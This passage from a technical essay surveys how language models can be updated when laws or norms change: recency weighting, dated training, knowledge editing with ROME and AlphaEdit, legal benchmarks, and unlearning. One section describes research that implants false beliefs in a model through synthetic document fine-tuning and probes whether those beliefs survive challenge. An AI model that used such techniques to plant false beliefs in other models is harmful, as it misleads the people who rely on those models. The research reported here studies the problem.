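where d stands for a document, a_d for its age in years and h for the half-life, the time in which a document loses half its weight. Developers can get the same effect on average by leaving the loss alone and drawing old documents less often.

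The table applies this to the 90-year-old rule, assuming that the old documents are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 90 years old, and that the new ones are three months old on average.

| Half-life | Total weight of the 9,000 old documents | Total weight of the 100 new documents | New rule's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 9,000 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 10 years | 1,391 | 98 | 6.6% |
| 1 year | 100 | 84 | 45.7% |

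Weighting documents by age with a ten-year half-life barely helps. A one-year half-life brings the new rule's share close to half, but a ten-year-old document then counts for about a thousandth of a brand-new one, and the 9,100 documents together carry as much weight as 184 brand-new ones. The discount also applies to everything else in the corpus, so a geometry textbook from 2016 loses as much weight as a tax handbook from the same year, even though the geometry is still correct. At the extreme, weighting amounts to removing old data altogether.

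Waiting also helps, and giving newer documents more weight shortens the wait. When the half-life is short compared with the time the old rule stood, documents written within the last half-life always carry about half of the total weight. If every new document states the new rule, a ten-year half-life therefore gives the new rule as much weight as the old one about ten years after the change, compared with 90 years without weighting.

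There is some evidence that favouring recent text improves models in general. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small models from scratch, each on web text from a single year, and tested them on text from other years. They measured the cost of a mismatch as

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. The cost grew steadily as the two years moved apart, and it grew faster when the training text was older than the test text. That is the situation of every model in use, since it learns from the past and answers questions later.

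Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all web text up to a cutoff with models trained only on the last five years. The recent text usually gave better predictions of the following year's web pages and biomedical abstracts, but it made no clear difference for scientific preprints. They therefore advise developers to sample old documents less often but not discard them. In a separate fine-tuning test, a model had to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities. With the same number of examples, training on only the latest year beat training on all earlier years by an average of 2.63 percentage points on the following year's data.

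These experiments measure a model's overall performance on the following year's text or tasks. Topics, vocabulary and the mix of websites all change from year to year, and superseded norms are a tiny part of that change. A model could improve on all of these measures and still produce the outdated answer that the President needs a good reason to dismiss an FTC commissioner.

The paper is mainly about how to evaluate models, but one of its results shows how old evidence can outweigh new. Thomas and colleagues ranked 19 models on a test of sorting scientific papers by subject, using the average of all their past scores. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average in each of 11 years because of its lead on older papers, although a version of Qwen3 32B performed best in ten of those years. Across 12 benchmarks, using only the previous year's score instead of the average cut the mean forecasting error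 by about a third, from 0.031 to 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecasting program that used the whole series of scores reduced it to 0.019.

### Attaching a date to each document

Weighting makes the old rule less likely in every answer, including answers about the past. A date lets the model keep both rules and choose between them. Instead of learning the probability of a continuation y given the text x, the model learns

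P(y | x, t; θ)

where t is the date. In the example, every document dated 1990 states the old rule and every document dated last month states the new one. The two groups no longer compete, so the new rule gets nearly all the probability for today even though it has only 1% of the statements, and no document loses any weight. A model that learned this perfectly would treat the old rule as an overruled precedent, still known but without authority over the present.

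Dhingra and colleagues at Google tried this in 2021 by putting a short label such as "year: 2014" in front of news text from 2010 to 2018. They tested their models with fill-in-the-blank sentences about facts that change, such as the football club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for (Real Madrid in 2012, Juventus in 2019). The scores below measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, with 100 as a perfect score.

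| Training method | Facts from 2010–18 | Facts from 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model, dated text | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The dates improved results by only 1.5 points on the years the models had trained on. A date can separate two facts only if the model has learned both, and a news corpus may mention a player's club just a few times in a given year. Larger models gained more from the dates. The gain shrank when the training text covered 2004 to 2018, probably because the model had to store facts for more years.

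Dates were more useful for updating a model. Further training on new articles tends to overwrite what a model without dates learned from old ones. The dated model could take in new articles without getting worse on earlier years, and with one-thirtieth of the training steps it did about as well as a model retrained from scratch. This property would be useful to a developer who wanted to add *Slaughter* without losing *Humphrey's*.

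A date of writing can still mislead. A judgment written in 2026 about a remote seller's sales in 2015 may correctly apply *Quill*, but training on it with the label "year: 2026" would lead the model to connect that rule with the present. Governatori and Rotolo needed two timelines to describe legal change, but a single label provides only one. Most other text is also dated less reliably than news articles. A web page may show the day its layout last changed, or no date at all.

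A much smaller experiment from October 2026 shows how hard it can be for a model to learn when a fact applies. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) considered a user who first prefers Boston and later Seattle. They stored invented facts of this kind in a small set of extra weights attached to Qwen2.5-3B, whose own weights stayed fixed. The model received the current time as 31 numbers that adjusted its internal calculations, and it had to answer from the question and the time alone.

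The model stored the facts well, recalling 92 of 100 in an early test without seeing them in the prompt. The main test used 62 pairs of questions, one about a time before an update and one about a time after. Each question came seven days after the relevant fact, an interval the researchers had kept out of training. The model answered none of the 62 pairs correctly. The score was 59 when the prompt contained the dated records up to the time of the question, and 62 when a search system supplied four of those records.

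In earlier runs, when tested on times it had seen in training, the model gave the new answer the higher probability in 79% of cases after an update and the old answer the higher probability in 88% of cases before one. It had apparently learned which answer to prefer at particular times, but not how to apply a date to a fact. Siavoshian and colleagues ran the main test on one small base model, with invented facts and only three training runs. Pretraining on millions of documents with the year written out would give a model far more practice, so the zero is weak evidence about the method of Dhingra and colleagues. But it does show that a model can store both versions of a fact and still fail to use the right one.

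### Tuning a model to a year

Most developers start with a model already trained on largely undated text. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning could make such a model answer as of a chosen year. They wrote 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The largest Llama 2 model had training data up to September 2022, yet its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

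Without tuning, the model scored 17.2 out of 100 against the correct answers for 2022. It scored 55.9 when each answer was compared with the correct answer from whichever year matched it best. The second score is higher partly because each answer had many more chances to match, but the gap also suggests that the model often gave answers that had once been correct. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning the year. This raised its 2022 score on other questions by 62%, to 27.9. Adding the year and a few examples to the prompt did almost as well, at 27.4.

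The tuning seems to have changed which year the model answered from more than the information it contained. Training on answers from randomly chosen years did not have the same effect, and the gains were no larger on questions that resembled the training questions. A copy tuned to 2010 did up to 2.8 times as well on that year's answers as the untuned model. Llama 2 therefore contained answers from both periods, and tuning on a few thousand examples could make it give either. The copy tuned to 2022 probably still contained the older answers, in which case the tuning had suppressed them. The experiment does not confirm this, because the researchers tuned the original model for each year and did not retune the 2022 copy to an earlier one.

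One variant came closer to what a lawyer would want because it dated its answers. For each training question, the researchers found the most recent year whose answer the model seemed to have learned, and trained the model to state that year before answering. This variant scored slightly lower for 2022, at 25.7, but a user who sees that an answer dates from 2017 knows to check it. A similar date on legal answers would work a little like a citator's signal, although it would show how old the model's information is, not whether the rule is still good law.

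It is unclear how far these results extend to norms. When a fact has changed five times since 2000, no outdated answer builds up the lead in the training data that a rule gains over 90 years. Tuning can also bring out the new answer only if it appeared often enough in the training data, which may not be the case shortly after an overruling.

### Training in order, and in separate modules

Another approach is to train on all the documents in order from oldest to newest, so that the newest text influences the weights last. Pilchen and colleagues (2026) found that this order makes a pretrained model's facts more up to date. *ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) had already tried it on legal texts, training models on one period at a time to sort British and European Union legislation by topic and to predict which human rights a case involved.

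The method improved results for later documents on three of the six datasets. On the others, the models fitted the most recent period too closely and lost useful knowledge from earlier ones. Santosh and colleagues got better results with techniques that protect earlier learning, such as including a sample of old documents in each new stage of training.

Machine-learning researchers call a model's loss of earlier knowledge "catastrophic forgetting" and try to prevent it with methods such as replay, which mixes old data into new training. In *LexTempus*, Santosh and Vuong (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice, in the order the courts issued them. Replay that favored recent judgments gave the best predictions of new text, but a case study led them to warn that mixing in old judgments can reinforce precedents that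 later ones should have displaced. When a court overrules a precedent, a model should forget only that rule, and neither ordinary training nor replay can target forgetting so precisely.

Santosh and Vuong proposed keeping the periods separate. Their system starts with a small add-on module and trains it on each judgment in turn. When the model suddenly gets worse at predicting new judgments, the system freezes the current module and starts another. For each new passage, it blends the modules, giving more weight to those trained on similar text. The table shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

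| Training method | European Court of Human Rights | EU Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning in date order | 3.22 | 5.28 |
| One add-on module | 2.53 | 4.72 |
| Replay favouring recent judgments | 2.45 | 4.63 |
| Separate modules, added as needed | 2.46 | 4.65 |

The modules almost matched replay while updating less than 1% as many weights, and they keep the older law intact. But the system chooses between modules by wording, without using the date. A new dispute over dismissing a commissioner would resemble decades of decisions under *Humphrey's*, so the blend might well draw heavily on the modules that had learned the old rule. Low perplexity also shows only that the model predicts the text of judgments well, not that it gets the law right.

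*TiMoE* (2025) trains separate modules on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024 and switches off every module whose data ends after the date of the question. A question about March 2017 therefore never reaches a module trained on text about an amendment from August 2017. The cutoff excludes later rules but not older ones, so for a question about today, every module is active, including those trained only on the old rule. Getting the right answer then depends on how the system weights the modules.

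Prior and colleagues point out that *ChronosLex* and *LexTempus* are both limited because they adapt only after new law appears in the training data. A ruling may take effect the day it is issued, before anyone has written enough about it to shift a model's weights.

### Why a later date is not the same as authority

The old legal maxim *lex posterior derogat legi priori* holds that a later law prevails over an earlier one, but it applies only to laws of equal rank that conflict. Other maxims limit it further. For example, a higher law prevails over a lower one, so a city ordinance from 2026 does not displace a constitution from 1789. Weighting training documents by age differs from applying this maxim, because most of the documents are not laws and have no legal force.

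The history of *Humphrey's* shows how favouring newer texts can go wrong. In 2025 several of them, including the Supreme Court's emergency orders, pointed towards the end of the 1935 rule without overruling it. A model that followed the latest texts might have produced the answer that the rule was already gone, which would have misstated the law at the time even though it was a good prediction. When the Court did overrule *Humphrey's*, it relied partly on *Myers*, a decision nine years older, so giving newer decisions more weight would have favoured *Humphrey's* over *Myers*.

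New documents also repeat outdated rules by mistake. Each opinion that quoted the "no set of facts" test after the Supreme Court had retired it would have counted as recent evidence for that test. Other new documents correctly apply an old rule because they concern old events.

Models may make the same mistake even without weighting. Prior and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fang and colleagues added invented publication dates to otherwise unchanged passages. Language models that ranked the passages by relevance consistently moved those with later dates up the list.

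A developer could label documents with their legal status as well as their date, marking the text of *Humphrey's*, for example, as "overruled June 29, 2026". The model would then have the same information a lawyer gets from a citator, with the same gaps. The thousands of handbooks and articles that repeat an overruled rule would need labels too, and no citator covers them. A developer's own rules should be easier to label. OpenAI, for instance, knows which version of its Model Spec is in force and when it replaced each earlier one.

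Social attitudes are the hardest case. Disapproval of marriage between black and white Americans faded gradually, so there is no status such as "overruled" to record, and a document's date is only a rough guide to the attitudes in it. Giving less weight to text from the 1950s would reduce the number of stories and advice columns that take the old view for granted. But it would not affect a comment posted last year by someone who still holds that view, or a new edition of a 1955 novel that carries this year's date.

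## Editing a single rule inside a model

Weighting or dating the training data affects everything a model learns from it. A developer who wants to change only one rule can instead edit the trained model's weights directly, which researchers call knowledge editing. The aim is for the model to give a new answer about that rule, for example that the President may dismiss an FTC commissioner at will, and otherwise behave as before.

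### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to that vector. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find which of these parts supply a fact such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle.

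"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes an experiment that ran the model GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. The second added random noise to the name of the subject, such as "Space Needle", which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. The third kept the noise but restored one internal vector from the first run, to measure how much of the lost probability came back. Restoring vectors in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect, mostly due to the feed-forward networks.

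Meng and colleagues treat a matrix W, part of the model's feed-forward network, as a store of facts. A vector k, the key, represents a subject. Multiplying k by W gives the value, v = Wk, which represents the information the model retrieves about that subject. To edit a fact, they change W so that the same key produces a different value.

### Deriving the edit

Let K hold the keys that the layer already uses, one in each column, and let V hold their values. Meng and colleagues assume that W is already the best fit between the two, which means it satisfies the least-squares condition

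WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix W′ should fit the old pairs as closely as possible while sending the chosen key k′ exactly to the new value v′. Adding that requirement with a Lagrange multiplier Λ, the standard device for minimising something under a constraint, changes the condition to

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk′ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk′ᵀ. Solving for W′, and then choosing Λ so that W′k′ = v′, gives

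W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, with Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′)

The numerator is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer gives now. C records which directions the existing keys use most, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. The matrix they add to W is a single column multiplied by a single row. Such a matrix has rank one, so the method is called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

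Vectors in a real layer have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how an edit can go wrong. Suppose the first number in a value counts towards the answer "only for cause" and the second towards "at will", and the model gives the answer with the larger number. W starts as the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The edit must map the FTC commissioner's key, (1, 0), to the value (0, 1), so the gap v′ − Wk′ is (−1, 1).

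| Official and key | Before the edit | Edit that ignores C | Edit with C from the first two keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC commissioner (1, 0) | (1, 0), for cause | (0, 1), at will | (0, 1), at will |
| Federal Reserve governor (2, 1) | (2, 1), for cause | (0, 3), at will | (2, 1), for cause |
| Cabinet secretary (0, 1) | (0, 1), at will | (0, 1), at will | (2, −1), for cause |

If an editor ignores C by setting it to the identity matrix, W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The FTC answer changes as intended, but the Federal Reserve answer also changes because the two keys overlap, even though the Supreme Court has upheld the governors' protection. Computing C from the FTC and Federal Reserve keys gives C⁻¹k′ = (1, −2), which is at right angles to the governor's key, so the governor's answer doesn't change. But the model now wrongly protects Cabinet secretaries. Including all three keys in C produces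 a compromise that gets both of the other answers wrong, because two dimensions can hold only two independent keys. A real layer has many more dimensions, but it also has to store many more associations.

In a real model, the editor first has to find the key k′ and the value v′. To find k′, ROME puts various short pieces of random text before the subject's name and averages the layer's activity at the name's last token. To find v′, it searches for a vector that makes the model complete a sentence with the new answer. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that an edit about a commissioner's job security does not change how the model describes what a commissioner is.

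### Testing an edit

Researchers usually judge an edit by four criteria. Success (or efficacy) means the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generality means it also gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded. Locality (or specificity) means its answers on other subjects do not change. Durability means the edit still holds, and the rest of the model still works, after many further edits.

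Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, for the first three tests. An edit counts as successful if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for success and 96.4% for generality. On neighbouring subjects, the edited model gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also scored 100% for success, but its score on neighbouring subjects fell to 40.4%. In one example, the model was edited to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After two rival methods made this edit, the model also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist. After ROME made it, the model still wrongly placed Millikan in astronomy, as it had before editing.

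Each of these scores comes from a model with one edit. Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store facts, and they did not intend it for large-scale updating.

### Protecting other knowledge with AlphaEdit

ROME balances the new fact against the old ones, so a little damage to the old ones is part of the solution. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict the edit to directions that existing knowledge does not use. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and compute a projection matrix P with the property that PK₀ = 0. Any change Δ then has no effect on those facts once it has passed through P, because

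(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Within that limit, AlphaEdit chooses the Δ that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

where K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and values and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term makes the new edits work, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects earlier edits. In the two-dimensional example, protecting only the Federal Reserve governor leaves one free direction, (1, −2). Without the term that keeps the change small, AlphaEdit would produce exactly the edit in the table's last column. Protecting the Cabinet secretary as well would leave no free direction, and no edit would be possible.

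Real layers rarely have completely unused directions, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if the sampled facts barely use it. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only knowledge that resembles the sample. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% for success and 94.2% for generality on CounterFact, while ROME scored 64.4% and 61.4%. But AlphaEdit's locality score was 67.9%, down from 89.5% in the unedited model, so the edits still damaged neighbouring facts.

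Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed these scores in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and then kept editing the models. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer to the old one. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
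| GPT2-XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the free directions fill up at around 5,000 edits. They cannot say whether GPT-J's recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. Other abilities declined too. Llama 3 8B's score on a reading test fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and it became worse at judging which requests to refuse. AlphaEdit did not work on Phi-3 or Gemma-2, which have a somewhat different internal design.

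They also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text even after 2,000 edits, when their scores looked excellent. The released code may be part of the cause. The usual tests compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model can pass them and still be unable to write a usable paragraph.

### LeKUBE: editing the law

A fact in CounterFact is usually a word or two long, but an article of a legal code can fill a paragraph. *LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this harder case. Annotators from law schools invented amendments to 180 articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, changing a penalty, the elements of an offence or the conduct an article covers. For each article, they wrote a multiple-choice question that describes a legal scenario and has a different answer after the amendment. GPT-4 drafted 642 true-or-false questions about what had changed,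 and human annotators filtered them.

The benchmark has five dimensions. For accuracy, the model must recite an amended article from its number and, in a separate task, name the article from its text. The true-or-false and scenario questions measure generality. Locality concerns 60 articles that the annotators did not change. Scalability compares updating one chapter at a time, each in a fresh copy of the model, with updating all nine chapters in one model. Retainability measures whether updates to the Criminal Law survive later updates to the Civil Code.

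Wang and colleagues tested four Chinese models with 6 to 13 billion weights. They compared two retrieval systems, two kinds of fine-tuning (training all the weights or only a small add-on called LoRA) and three methods they class as editing. The editing methods were ROME; Knowledge Neurons, which alters individual units that seem to hold a fact; and Self-Edit, in which the model writes questions and answers about the new article and then trains on them. The first four columns of scores are for Baichuan2-13B, in per cent, and the last is for ChatGLM3, ChatLaw and LegalAID, in that order.

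| Method | Recite article | Name article | True or false | Scenario | Scenario, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.1 | 50.6 | 55.3 | 42.2 | 41.7 / 27.2 / 37.2 |
| Correct article in prompt | 32.2 | 98.9 | 66.8 | 64.4 | 49.4 / 45.0 / 43.9 |
| Retrieval by shared words | 7.2 | 87.2 | 58.1 | 45.0 | 40.6 / 22.8 / 35.0 |
| Retrieval by meaning | 1.1 | 90.0 | 51.1 | 43.3 | 36.1 / 29.4 / 32.2 |
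| Full fine-tuning | 76.7 | 41.1 | 58.4 | 44.4 | 40.0 / 0 / 40.0 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.1 | 46.7 | 55.1 | 42.2 | 41.1 / 27.2 / 35.0 |
| Self-Edit | 100 | 0.6 | 55.6 | 46.7 | 33.3 / 36.7 / 37.8 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 1.1 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 42.2 | 41.7 / 27.2 / 36.7 |
| ROME | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38.9 / 0 / 0 |

ROME's zero scores come from models that the editing broke. When asked to name an article, the edited Baichuan2 never named any. Wang and colleagues had given ROME each article's name as the subject and its whole text as the new answer, and had repeated this 180 times, which is far from the use ROME's designers intended. When the team edited Baichuan2 one chapter at a time, it still scored 35.6% on the scenarios.

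Reciting an amended article is weak evidence that a model can identify or apply it. After Self-Edit, Baichuan2 could recite every amended article, but it could name almost none of them from their text and did only slightly better on the scenarios than with no update. Full fine-tuning produced a similar imbalance, and its training examples used the same request to recite an article as the test did. Among the methods that alter weights, Knowledge Neurons did the least damage to unchanged articles, probably because it changed almost nothing.

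Retrieval preserved unchanged law best, but it helped far less on the scenarios than giving the model the correct article. Finding the article from the facts of a dispute was evidently a large part of the difficulty. Editing with ROME was also slow, taking 3,400 seconds for the 180 articles, while full fine-tuning took 1,809 seconds on half as many processors.

Editing also performed poorly in later work on law. *AUTOLAW* (Nguyen, Pham and Sun, 2025) tested ten editing methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using scenarios with subtle breaches of Singapore's regulations, such as a commuter discreetly eating a sandwich on a train. Nine of the methods left the model unreliable or unusable. The tenth, WISE, scored well, but apparently by answering "Yes" to everything. Preference training and retrieval both improved the detection of breaches. Because the task was to recognise breaches rather than to replace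 an old rule with a new one, *AUTOLAW* is weaker evidence about amendments than LeKUBE.

A moral judgment attaches to an action more than to a named thing, so norms that are not law raise a further question about what the key should be. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgments in GPT2-XL by taking the key from the last token of the phrase describing the action.

### Implanting a belief with documents

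Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) asked whether an edited model merely repeats a new fact or uses it like anything else it knows. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible recent events, some were technical falsehoods, and some were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. One false fact was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

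Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. The first stated the false fact in a persuasive prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, which received the fact and its background as a list of single sentences. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. Another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that took the false fact for granted, and they fine-tuned Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

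The researchers tested whether the model applied an implanted fact in tasks that depended on it but didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, except with the absurd facts. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest, and giving it more rewordings of the fact did not reliably help.

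The researchers then challenged the false beliefs in three ways. They told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that agreed with the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Beliefs instilled by prompting or AlphaEdit failed these tests. Most beliefs instilled by training on synthetic documents survived, but some of the absurd ones did not. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

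The internal comparison used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, trained to tell true statements from false ones. After prompting or document training, the probe generally classed the implanted fact as true and the real one as false. A stricter probe, also trained on implanted facts, still identified most of the false implanted facts in a smaller model. It missed only the most plausible, which were all of the invented events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it. A detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieves an implanted fact, because the probe could be detecting stylistic quirks of the synthetic documents.

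Models trained on many kinds of documents applied a fact to related tasks much better than models trained on paraphrases of one text, though both methods worked for direct questions. Attributing the documents to respected institutions, invented ones or nobody made no clear difference. In this kind of training, a court's authority to overrule a precedent may therefore matter much less than how consistently the documents apply the new rule and in how many settings.

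A real overruling should be easier to implant than most of these facts because it is true and plausible. The documents could also give dates and explain what the old rule was, details that don't fit naturally into ROME's format of subject, relation and answer. But Slocum and colleagues tested only factual beliefs, and training might implant the belief that a rule has changed without changing the model's conduct.

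### What else should change

When *Slaughter* overruled *Humphrey's*, it changed the answers to some questions about removal, left others unchanged and made a few uncertain. A good edit to a model would have to reproduce this pattern.

| Question about the law | Before June 29, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| May the President dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause? | No | Yes |
| Is *Humphrey's* still good law? | Yes | No |
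| May he dismiss a member of the National Labor Relations Board without cause? | No, under *Humphrey's* | Very probably yes |
| May he dismiss a Federal Reserve governor without cause? | No | No |
| What reasons for dismissal does the FTC's founding statute list? | Inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance | The same |
| Did the law in 2015 protect FTC commissioners? | Yes | Yes |
| Does *Wiener* still protect a body that only judges claims? | Yes | Presumably, in lower courts |
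| May the President dismiss a Tax Court judge without cause? | No | The Court left this open |

The standard test of locality would mark some of these answers wrongly. CounterFact checks other subjects that shared the old answer and gives an edit a better score if their answers stay the same. That makes sense for buildings, since moving the Space Needle to Paris should not move the rest of Seattle. But members of the National Labor Relations Board shared the FTC's old answer because both protections rested on *Humphrey's*, so an edit that left the Board's answer unchanged would pass the test even though that answer was now legally wrong.

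ROME also cannot follow the legal connection. In the two-dimensional example, the edit spread to the Federal Reserve because its key was similar to the FTC's, regardless of the reasons for the two agencies' protections. A lawyer updating a memo on removal would check whether each agency's protection depended on *Humphrey's*.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, measured this kind of failure in a setting where they could calculate the right answer. They trained a small model on artificial sentences about people and things. In these sentences, for example, a person's place of education made certain occupations more likely. They then edited single facts and compared the model with an ideal reasoner that updated its beliefs by the rules of probability. The model learned each edited fact, but when an edit should also have changed the answer to a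 related question, the model answered that question correctly only 1% of the time. Hase and colleagues acknowledge a larger model might do better.

### Is there a right answer?

Their deeper objection is that there is no agreed account of what an edit should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both Canadian or both something else, and philosophers have no settled method for choosing. The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes, which editors rarely check. Editing therefore faces the unsolved problems of belief revision, the field whose standard theory also fits changes in law poorly.

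Hase and colleagues also doubt that a language model has one set of beliefs to edit. It learned from many authors and may imitate different ones in different contexts, so an edit might change what it writes in the style of a news report but not in the style of a 1990s legal brief. Nothing in pretraining teaches a model to revise its beliefs, because the training text does not change while the model learns.

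Hase and colleagues offer some replies to the problems they raise. Training assistants to be truthful pushes them towards a single, fairly coherent view, and models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable. They think editing is necessary and want better tests of it. Yuval Pinter and Michael Elhadad had concluded the opposite in 2023 and recommended alternatives such as updating the documents that a retrieval system searches. Slocum and colleagues write out the consequences of a new fact in advance. Their documents describe a whole world in which the fact holds, so the model has less to work out.

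That answer suits law well. After an overruling, lawyers can often list which related rules no longer hold and which still do. Where the Court has left a question open, the correct answer is that it is open. The objection is much more damaging to an editing method that supplies one sentence and relies on the model to infer the related changes.

### Whether the old answer survives

A ROME edit is a weak form of suppression, because the old answer usually survives it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes the edited matrix as the original plus a rank-one matrix and uses that form to identify which layer an editor has changed. Anyone who knows the added matrix can subtract it and recover the original model. The old association can also survive in ordinary use, because ROME changes a fact in one direction only. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the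 iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact stated with Seattle first. A model edited to answer that the President may dismiss an FTC commissioner at will might still include the FTC when a user asks which agencies' members are protected from such dismissal.

AlphaEdit has the same limit because it also adds a change to weights that otherwise stay the same. Its projection is meant to preserve other knowledge, which includes any other routes by which the model can reach the old answer. Its edits fail when the model is challenged, which fits this explanation, but in Slocum and colleagues' tests many of the edits had not worked properly even before the challenge.

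Training on synthetic documents changes a model more deeply, but the old answer can survive that too. When Slocum and colleagues used such documents to teach the cake fact to Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, it sometimes recalled that 350°F is the common advice but no longer treated it as authoritative, and settled on 450°F. A relearning test, using baking texts that mention no temperatures, could show how firmly the change holds.

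## Unlearning what a model was trained on

Editing writes a new answer into a model but usually leaves the old one somewhere in its weights. In machine unlearning, a developer picks out documents the model should not have learned from, then changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them.

Nearly all of this work concerns private, copyrighted or hazardous information, and very little concerns norms. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists privacy, copyright and safety as the field's aims. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) gives a similar list and calls current solutions immature. A person may demand that a company delete her data, or a government may worry that a model contains too much information about viruses. In such cases nobody wants the model to keep the material as history, whereas a lawyer wants it to keep an overruled precedent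 that way.

### The model that never saw the data

Call the training data D, the part to forget F (the forget set) and the rest R. The developer could discard the model and train a new one on R alone. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, treat that retrained model as the standard for judging every other method. Training involves chance, because the starting weights are random, so two training runs on R produce two different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions. If Θ′ is the unlearned model and Θ_R a retrained one, exact unlearning requires

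ℒ(Θ′) = ℒ(Θ_R)

where ℒ stands for the distribution over all the models that could result. Approximate unlearning allows a small distance between the two distributions. One common version requires, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

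Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this and use other names, such as suppression, editing or refusal, for methods that only change what a model writes. They object partly to how methods are tested. The TOFU benchmark compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, but several later studies used it without the retrained model and counted a method as successful if the model stopped giving the right answers. A model that refused every question would do very well on that measure, although a retrained model would guess, and some of its guesses would be partly right.

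The strict definition is hard to apply because few people can afford to retrain a large model just to check whether a cheaper method gives the same result. A model can also meet the definition and still learn from R what the developer wanted removed, which matters a great deal for norms.

### Retraining one part

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described the best-known method of exact unlearning in 2021. The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' answers, for instance by a vote. To remove a document's influence, the developer deletes it and retrains only the model that was trained on it. Saving copies of each model during training reduces the retraining further, because it can start from the last copy made before the model trained on the document.

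Most of the saving disappears when the material is scattered. If k documents fall at random into s parts, the expected number of parts to retrain is

s · (1 − (1 − 1/s)^k)

If the training data is split into 20 parts, with a separate model trained on each, forgetting one document requires retraining one model, forgetting ten requires retraining about eight, and forgetting a hundred requires retraining nearly all 20. The *Quill* rule on sales tax stood for 26 years and probably appears in thousands of documents, so forgetting it would probably require retraining every model.

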